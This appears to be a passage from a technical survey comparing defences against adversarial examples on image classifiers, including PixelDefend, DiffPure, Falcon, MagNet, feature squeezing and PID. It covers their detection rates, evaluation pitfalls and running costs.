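PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and multiplies the pixel probabilities to estimate how probable the whole image is. It flags an input whose probability ranks very low among those of the training images. This rank works much like a conformal p-value, except that the comparison set is the training data. To purify an image, PixelDefend searches within a fixed distance of it for a more probable one. The detection test doesn't use f's output, so f's ordinary mistakes can't cause false alarms, but the test misses alterations that leave the image looking ordinary.

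DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. The defender picks a noise level t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the image with random noise:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and f classifies the result. With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 43/255 relative to the image, about five times an attacker's limit of 8/255. This noise overwhelms the attacker's alteration, and the diffusion model replaces the lost detail with detail typical of clean images.

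A higher t* removes more of the attack and more of the image. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), raising DiffPure's t* from 0.0075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.38% to 89.23% and raised accuracy under attack from 77.62% to 81.56%. Beyond some point, accuracy under attack falls too. In a test in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), raising t* from 0.3 to 0.4 cut clean accuracy from 72.85% to 61.71% and accuracy under attack from 48.24% to 41.67%.

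Purifiers rarely recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they mostly smooth the changes into a consistent direction and less often restore f's original response. Diffusion purifiers also changed clean images considerably, which helps explain why purification lowers accuracy even without an attack.

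### Falcon

Falcon, which Shen, Bi and colleagues, in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, adds noise without removing it again. It assumes that an adversarial example lies closer to a class boundary than a clean image does, so that the right amount of noise changes f's answer on the adversarial example only. Falcon needs just the labels and confidence scores that a commercial service returns, and it works as follows:

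1. An autoencoder trained on clean images reconstructs the input. The difference between the input and the reconstruction, n, gives the pattern of the noise. It is mostly fine detail, which matters less to the classification than the main shapes.
2. A small network reads n and chooses an intensity σ.
3. f classifies both x and x + σn.
4. The score is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, plus 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of probabilities. The cosine similarity is 1 when the lists are identical.

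On ImageNet, Falcon caught 90% of examples from DSA, an attack designed for commercial services, but only 51% when plain Gaussian noise replaced the pattern. The intensity network mattered less, since Falcon still caught 85% with σ fixed at 1.0.

This is because the network is trained to minimise 1/σ + 0.1‖(x + σn) − x‖. The first term rewards strong noise and the second penalises distance from the original image. The second term equals 0.1σ‖n‖, so if the distance is the ordinary L2 norm, the sum is smallest at σ = √(10/‖n‖). The best intensity therefore depends only on the size of n, and a defender could calculate it without a network. The objective also doesn't involve f, so the training doesn't force clean images to keep their labels, and whether they do has to be tested.

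Shen and colleagues ran that test on image-recognition services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, using four attacks that don't need the model's details. They summarise the result as about 80% detection at 5% false positives, which is cautious, since the individual detection rates run from 78% to 96% and average 87%. But they tested each service on only 100 clean images, so the 5% rate represents five images and is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The rate is exactly 5% on all six services, which suggests that the researchers used the same images to set each threshold and to measure the false-positive rate.

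Two of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, checking only whether the label changed flagged 5.28% of clean images and caught 87.25% of DSA examples. The full score ranks every input whose label changes at least as high as any input whose label stays the same. At 5% false positives, it should therefore flag only inputs whose labels change, so it can catch at most 87.25% of the attacks, but the reported rate is 90.02%. Although the gap is small, the two results can't come from the same images under the same conditions.

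Falcon needs training images that resemble those it will protect. A version trained on CIFAR-10 caught 85% of attacks on CIFAR-10, 59% on ImageNet and 6% on photographs of faces. A hospital or bank that buys a face-recognition service would have to supply its own clean photographs of faces to train Falcon.

### Who ran the comparisons, and what they found

Feldsar and colleagues tested three of these methods on the same attacks as their shallow surrogates. They used only the detecting parts of MagNet and PixelDefend, so the table doesn't show how the complete systems would perform. Each cell gives the average detection rate and the false-positive rate:

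| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 100% at 5.32% | 91.67% at 7.27% | 79.36% at 7.29% |
| PixelDefend | 98.38% at 5.04% | 64.75% at 5.93% | 40.62% at 5.47% |
| Feature squeezing | 97.09% at 3.02% | 62.41% at 4.45% | 39.15% at 3.04% |

The surrogates' distance check, at 92%, 98% and 88%, was behind all three on MNIST and ahead of them on the harder datasets.

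On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing and PixelDefend had nearly opposite weaknesses, which their average detection rates don't show. Feature squeezing caught 96% of Carlini–Wagner examples, but none from BIM or PGD and at most 3% from FGSM. An example just across the class boundary goes back over it when the filter removes part of the change, whereas a PGD example is so far past the boundary that f still gives it the wrong label after squeezing. PixelDefend caught nearly all PGD examples at perturbation limits of 0.2 and 0.3, but flagged Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA examples about as often as clean images, because those attacks change a photograph too little to make it improbable. MagNet's detection rates varied less between attacks, though it caught only 35% to 54% of FGSM examples.

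MagNet's results also depended on the examples used to choose its settings. On Fashion-MNIST, it caught every BIM example when Feldsar and colleagues chose the settings using BIM examples, and none when they used DeepFool examples. The choice of f also matters. With the deeper DualPath network as f on MNIST, MagNet's average fell to 97.12% and PixelDefend's to 79.96%, while feature squeezing's rose to 99.27%, along with its false-positive rate.

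Results for feature squeezing can depend heavily on who runs the test. Xu and colleagues published an average of 83.6% for FGSM-type attacks on CIFAR-10, which Feldsar and colleagues couldn't reproduce. Against Carlini–Wagner on the same dataset, Feldsar and colleagues got the higher figure. They measured 96%, while Shen and colleagues, who ran every competing method at its default settings and allowed 5% false positives, measured 5.55%. The protected models and the attack settings differ, but a gap of 90 points is too large for either figure to be a reliable guide to the method in general.

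Shen and colleagues also tested a surrogate detector, MIAED, which trains a small extra network and flags any input that this network and f label differently. Averaged over ten attacks on 1,000-class ImageNet, MIAED caught 71% of adversarial examples at a 10.6% false positive rate. Falcon caught 92%, MagNet 54% and feature squeezing 54%, each at a 5% false positive rate. The comparison between Falcon and this weak surrogate is fair, but it doesn't show how Falcon would compare with a large transformer used as g.

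Han and colleagues did use a large transformer, and they turned DiffPure into a detector by measuring the L1 distance between f's probabilities before and after purification. Average AUCs over their ten attack settings were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, normal f | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained f | ImageNet, normal f | ImageNet, adversarially trained f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 82.36% | 63.80% | 76.14% | 67.34% |
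| DiffPure as a detector | 94.59% | 71.26% | 92.83% | 67.43% |
| PID | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |

Feature squeezing again detected strong attacks poorly. On ImageNet with a normal f, its AUC against PGD at 8/255 was 24.48%, far below chance, because squeezing changed f's answers more on clean images than on adversarial ones. DiffPure reached 97.59% on the same attack because its noise is strong enough to change f's wrong answer.

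In all three comparisons, the testers had developed one of the methods being compared, and their own method performed better except on MNIST.

### Why DiffPure detected less with an adversarially trained f

The fall of about 23 to 25 points has the same cause as PID's drop with the L1 distance. An adversarially trained f is less confident, so its probabilities move only a little when purification removes the attack. For an attacked picture of a cat, the probabilities for cat, dog and horse might go from (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) to (0.46, 0.40, 0.14), an L1 distance of 0.12. Purification also disturbs clean images. If it changes f's output on a clean picture of a cat from (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) to (0.48, 0.32, 0.20), the distance is 0.24, and the detector ranks the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one.

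The results for single attacks on CIFAR-10 agree with this. Against PGD at 1/255, which barely gets an image across the boundary, DiffPure's AUC with the adversarially trained f was 50.81%, about the same as guessing. At 8/255 it was 74.55%. Han and colleagues also found that DiffPure needed more noise with the adversarially trained models, and more noise disturbs clean images more. They raised t* from 0.10 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.15 to 0.30 on ImageNet.

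The detector EPS-AD also uses a diffusion model, but it measures how unusual the image itself is instead of comparing f's answers. Its average on ImageNet rose from 85.80% to 91.53% when f was adversarially trained. Fooling a robust f takes a larger change, which makes the image look less natural, and f's low confidence does no harm because the detector doesn't use it.

Part of DiffPure's disadvantage comes from the scoring formula. Han and colleagues scored DiffPure by the L1 distance and PID by 1 − g_y(x). When they scored PID by the L1 distance too, with the adversarially trained f on CIFAR-10, it fell to 78.94%, which cuts its lead over DiffPure from about 28 points to about 8. With a normal f, the lead is about 4 points with either formula for PID. DiffPure might have done better with the score 1 − f_y(T(x)), the probability that f, after purification, gives to classes other than its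 first answer. It probably wouldn't have caught up entirely, because this score works best when the second prediction is confident on clean images, and an adversarially trained f isn't confident on them.

### A common account of costs

Detection rates and AUCs can't measure how well a purifier works if it answers every input. A fairer evaluation counts how many of 100 clean inputs the system answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses, and does the same for 100 attacked inputs, where a wrong answer means that the attack succeeded.

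*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tests one 2×2 median filter both as a way to clean images and as a detector, using the same CIFAR-10 classifier, so the two uses can be compared directly. Without the filter, the classifier was right on 78.3% of clean images and 0% of images altered by the three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Filtering images before classification lowered accuracy on clean images to 73.0% and raised accuracy on attacked images to between 66% and 71%. As a detector, the filter caught 95.27% of attacks and wrongly flagged 20.27% of clean images.

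Purification let through about 30 attacks in 100 and rejected no images, while detection let through 5 in 100 and rejected a fifth of the clean images. The detection threshold maximised accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so an operator who expects few attacks would set it higher and miss more of them. Xu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the classifier, whose predictions were unstable on many clean images. They recommend detection over purification because an attacker facing a purifier only needs to fool f on the filtered image, whereas an attacker facing a detector has to fool f on the original and keep its outputs on the two images similar.

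### How well DiffPure survives stronger attacks

DiffPure's place in the account depends on whose attack one believes. To attack it with full knowledge, an attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, which runs through dozens of denoising steps and takes more memory than is usually available. Researchers have used several shortcuts, and the accuracy they report on CIFAR-10 differs accordingly:

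| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gradient that treats the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.45% |
| AutoAttack, in DiffPure's original evaluation | 70.64% |
| A later re-evaluation | 45.83% |

The top figure comes from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, the other two from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The top figure relies on a shortcut called BPDA, which runs the purifier normally and then works out the direction of attack as if the output were the same as the input. This is nearly true of a blur or JPEG compression, and BPDA works well against both. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, it is far from true of diffusion purifiers, which is why BPDA does so badly against them. An accuracy of 81% under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of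 robustness.

The original evaluation estimated the gradient with a numerical method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) objected that the estimate depends on the quality of the solver, and that nobody had compared AutoAttack with simpler attacks that use the full gradient. It proposed a closer approximation of the denoising process. Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided approximation by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes longer. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even these tests are too lenient, because Lee and Kim's attack still lacked the full gradient and Chen and colleagues' attack used too few steps or too few random samples. The true figure could be below 46%.

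*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a failed attack can make a diffusion purifier look much more robust than it is. The researchers first trained a network to imitate the purifier and used that network's gradients for the attack, which left accuracy at 69%, compared with 70.7% on clean images. A second attack, which ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors, reduced accuracy to an average of 19.9%.

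DiffPure also draws new random noise each time it runs, so the classifier can label the same image correctly once and incorrectly later. If it mislabels an attacked image on 20% of runs, an attacker who submits that image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Average accuracy over single attempts doesn't reflect this higher risk.

Purifiers without a diffusion model may work as well as those with one, but the evidence is weak. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that a purifier called MAEP beat DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, on both clean and attacked images. But on CIFAR-100, MAEP and another purifier, DISCO, were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker can always submit the clean image unchanged, so accuracy against the best possible attack can't exceed clean accuracy. The tests must have used attacks much weaker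 than the best possible.

### The account filled in

The table applies the common account to CIFAR-10. An "unaware" attacker ignores the defence, and an "informed" one takes it into account. PID's threshold flags 5% of the clean images that f classifies correctly. The figures for PID are limits derived from the published accuracies and AUCs, assuming that this threshold is below 0.5.

| Defence and attack | 100 clean inputs: right / wrong / refused | 100 attacked inputs: right / refused / wrong |
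|---|---|---|
| Median filter as purifier, unaware | 73 / 27 / 0 | 66–71 / 0 / 29–34 |
| Median filter as detector, unaware | 58–78 / 1–22 / 20 | 0 / 95 / 5 |
| PID, normal f, unaware (AutoAttack, 8/255) | 88 / at most 2 / 11–12 | 0 / at least 74 / at most 26 |
| PID, normal f, informed (8/255) | 88 / at most 2 / 11–12 | 0 / at most 61 / at least 39 |
| DiffPure, original evaluation, informed | 90 / 10 / 0 | 71 / 0 / 29 |
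| DiffPure, later re-evaluation, informed | 90 / 10 / 0 | 46 / 0 / 54 |
| Adversarially trained VGG19 alone (AutoAttack, 8/255) | 74 / 26 / 0 | 37 / 0 / 63 |

The rows come from different classifiers, so differences of a few points mean nothing. The detectors' attacked inputs are all successful adversarial examples, but those for DiffPure and the adversarially trained VGG19 include images that the system misclassifies even without an attack. Such images account for about 10 of DiffPure's 54 wrong answers.

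On clean inputs, PID gives far fewer wrong answers than DiffPure, but it refuses about one input in nine. If nobody is attacking, PID is the better choice when a refusal does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a wrong answer. This is easily the case for a medical image that a doctor can look at instead, but it may not be for a service that has to label millions of photographs without staff.

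The figures don't show which defence is better against informed attackers. PID lets through at least 39 of 100 successful examples, possibly many more, and DiffPure gives wrong answers to at least 54 of 100 attacked images. But DiffPure still classifies nearly half of the attacked images correctly, which no detector can do. It also compares well with adversarial training, which in this example loses more accuracy on clean images and does no better under attack, though VGG19 is an old network and newer ones resist attacks better.

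Falcon isn't in the table because Shen and colleagues don't report f's accuracy on the clean images Falcon accepts. They also tested informed attackers. At 5% false positives, Falcon caught at least 60% of these attackers' examples when its training images were similar to the service's, and 52% when its training images covered only some of the service's classes. On an attack designed to break detectors, Falcon caught 64% of examples, the small surrogate MIAED 10%, MagNet 1% and feature squeezing almost none.

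These results are better than most, but one suggests that the attack on Falcon was poor at finding inputs that get past it, as the early attacks on DiffPure were. When an informed attacker could change each colour value by up to 75/255 instead of 8/255, Falcon's AUC fell only from 91.4% to 87.5%. A limit about nine times as large should have let the attacker lower it much further.

### Running costs

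A surrogate detector runs f once and g once. Self-comparison runs f at least twice, and a purifier runs f once after cleaning the image. Shen and colleagues timed several detectors with f on their own computer and with f as a remote service from Baidu:

| Detector | Queries to f | Time, local f | Time, Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIAED (small surrogate) | 1 | 0.15 s | 1.52 s |
| Feature squeezing | 4 | 0.01 s | 2.80 s |
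| MagNet | 2 | 0.18 s | 1.40 s |
| Falcon | 2 | 0.20 s | 1.60 s |
| Gaussian noise, repeated | about 1,000 | 4.00 s | 700 s |

Feature squeezing is by far the fastest when f is local, because the filters take almost no time. When f is remote, each query takes about 0.7 seconds, which changes the ranking by speed. If the provider charges per query, self-comparison also costs two to four times as much as using f alone, while a surrogate adds no query charges. PID's transformer is much larger than MIAED's network and would take longer than 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it runs only once per image.

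DiffPure requires the most computation of the main methods. *ADBM* reports that the original version takes dozens of denoising steps per image, each a full run of the diffusion model. If one such run takes about as long as one run of PID's transformer, DiffPure takes dozens of times as long per image as the surrogate. Using DiffPure as a detector doesn't reduce the computation, since it has to purify every image and then run f twice.

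### Choosing between them, and combining them

The strongest reason to choose purification is that the system has to give an answer. A camera that reads road signs can't reject one sign in nine, whereas a purifier can try to recover the right label. Purification lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images, and DiffPure also adds a delay that may be too long for a road-sign camera. A surrogate fits better where a person or a safe default can take over after an alarm and the defender has a good second model for the task. Where no such model exists, as when a third party protects a commercial service with unknown classes, self-comparison may be the only option, and Falcon has the best published results for that case. Feature squeezing takes little enough compute to add almost anywhere, but PGD evades it so easily that it shouldn't be the only defence.

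MagNet and PixelDefend combine detection with purification, but none of the comparisons above includes a surrogate used together with a purifier. The two could be combined by returning f's answer when f and g agree and purifying only the inputs they disagree on. With PID's figures, the purifier would run on about 11 or 12 clean images in 100, which would avoid most of DiffPure's computation. But these would be the hardest images, so the purifier's accuracy on them would probably be well below 90%.

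This arrangement would do little against an informed attacker, who could succeed either by making f and g agree on a wrong label or by making them disagree and fooling the purifier. A stricter rule would answer only when f, g and f on the purified image all give the same label. The attacker would then have to fool all three at once, but the system would also refuse more clean images than PID does alone, because it would refuse any clean image on which the three labels differ.
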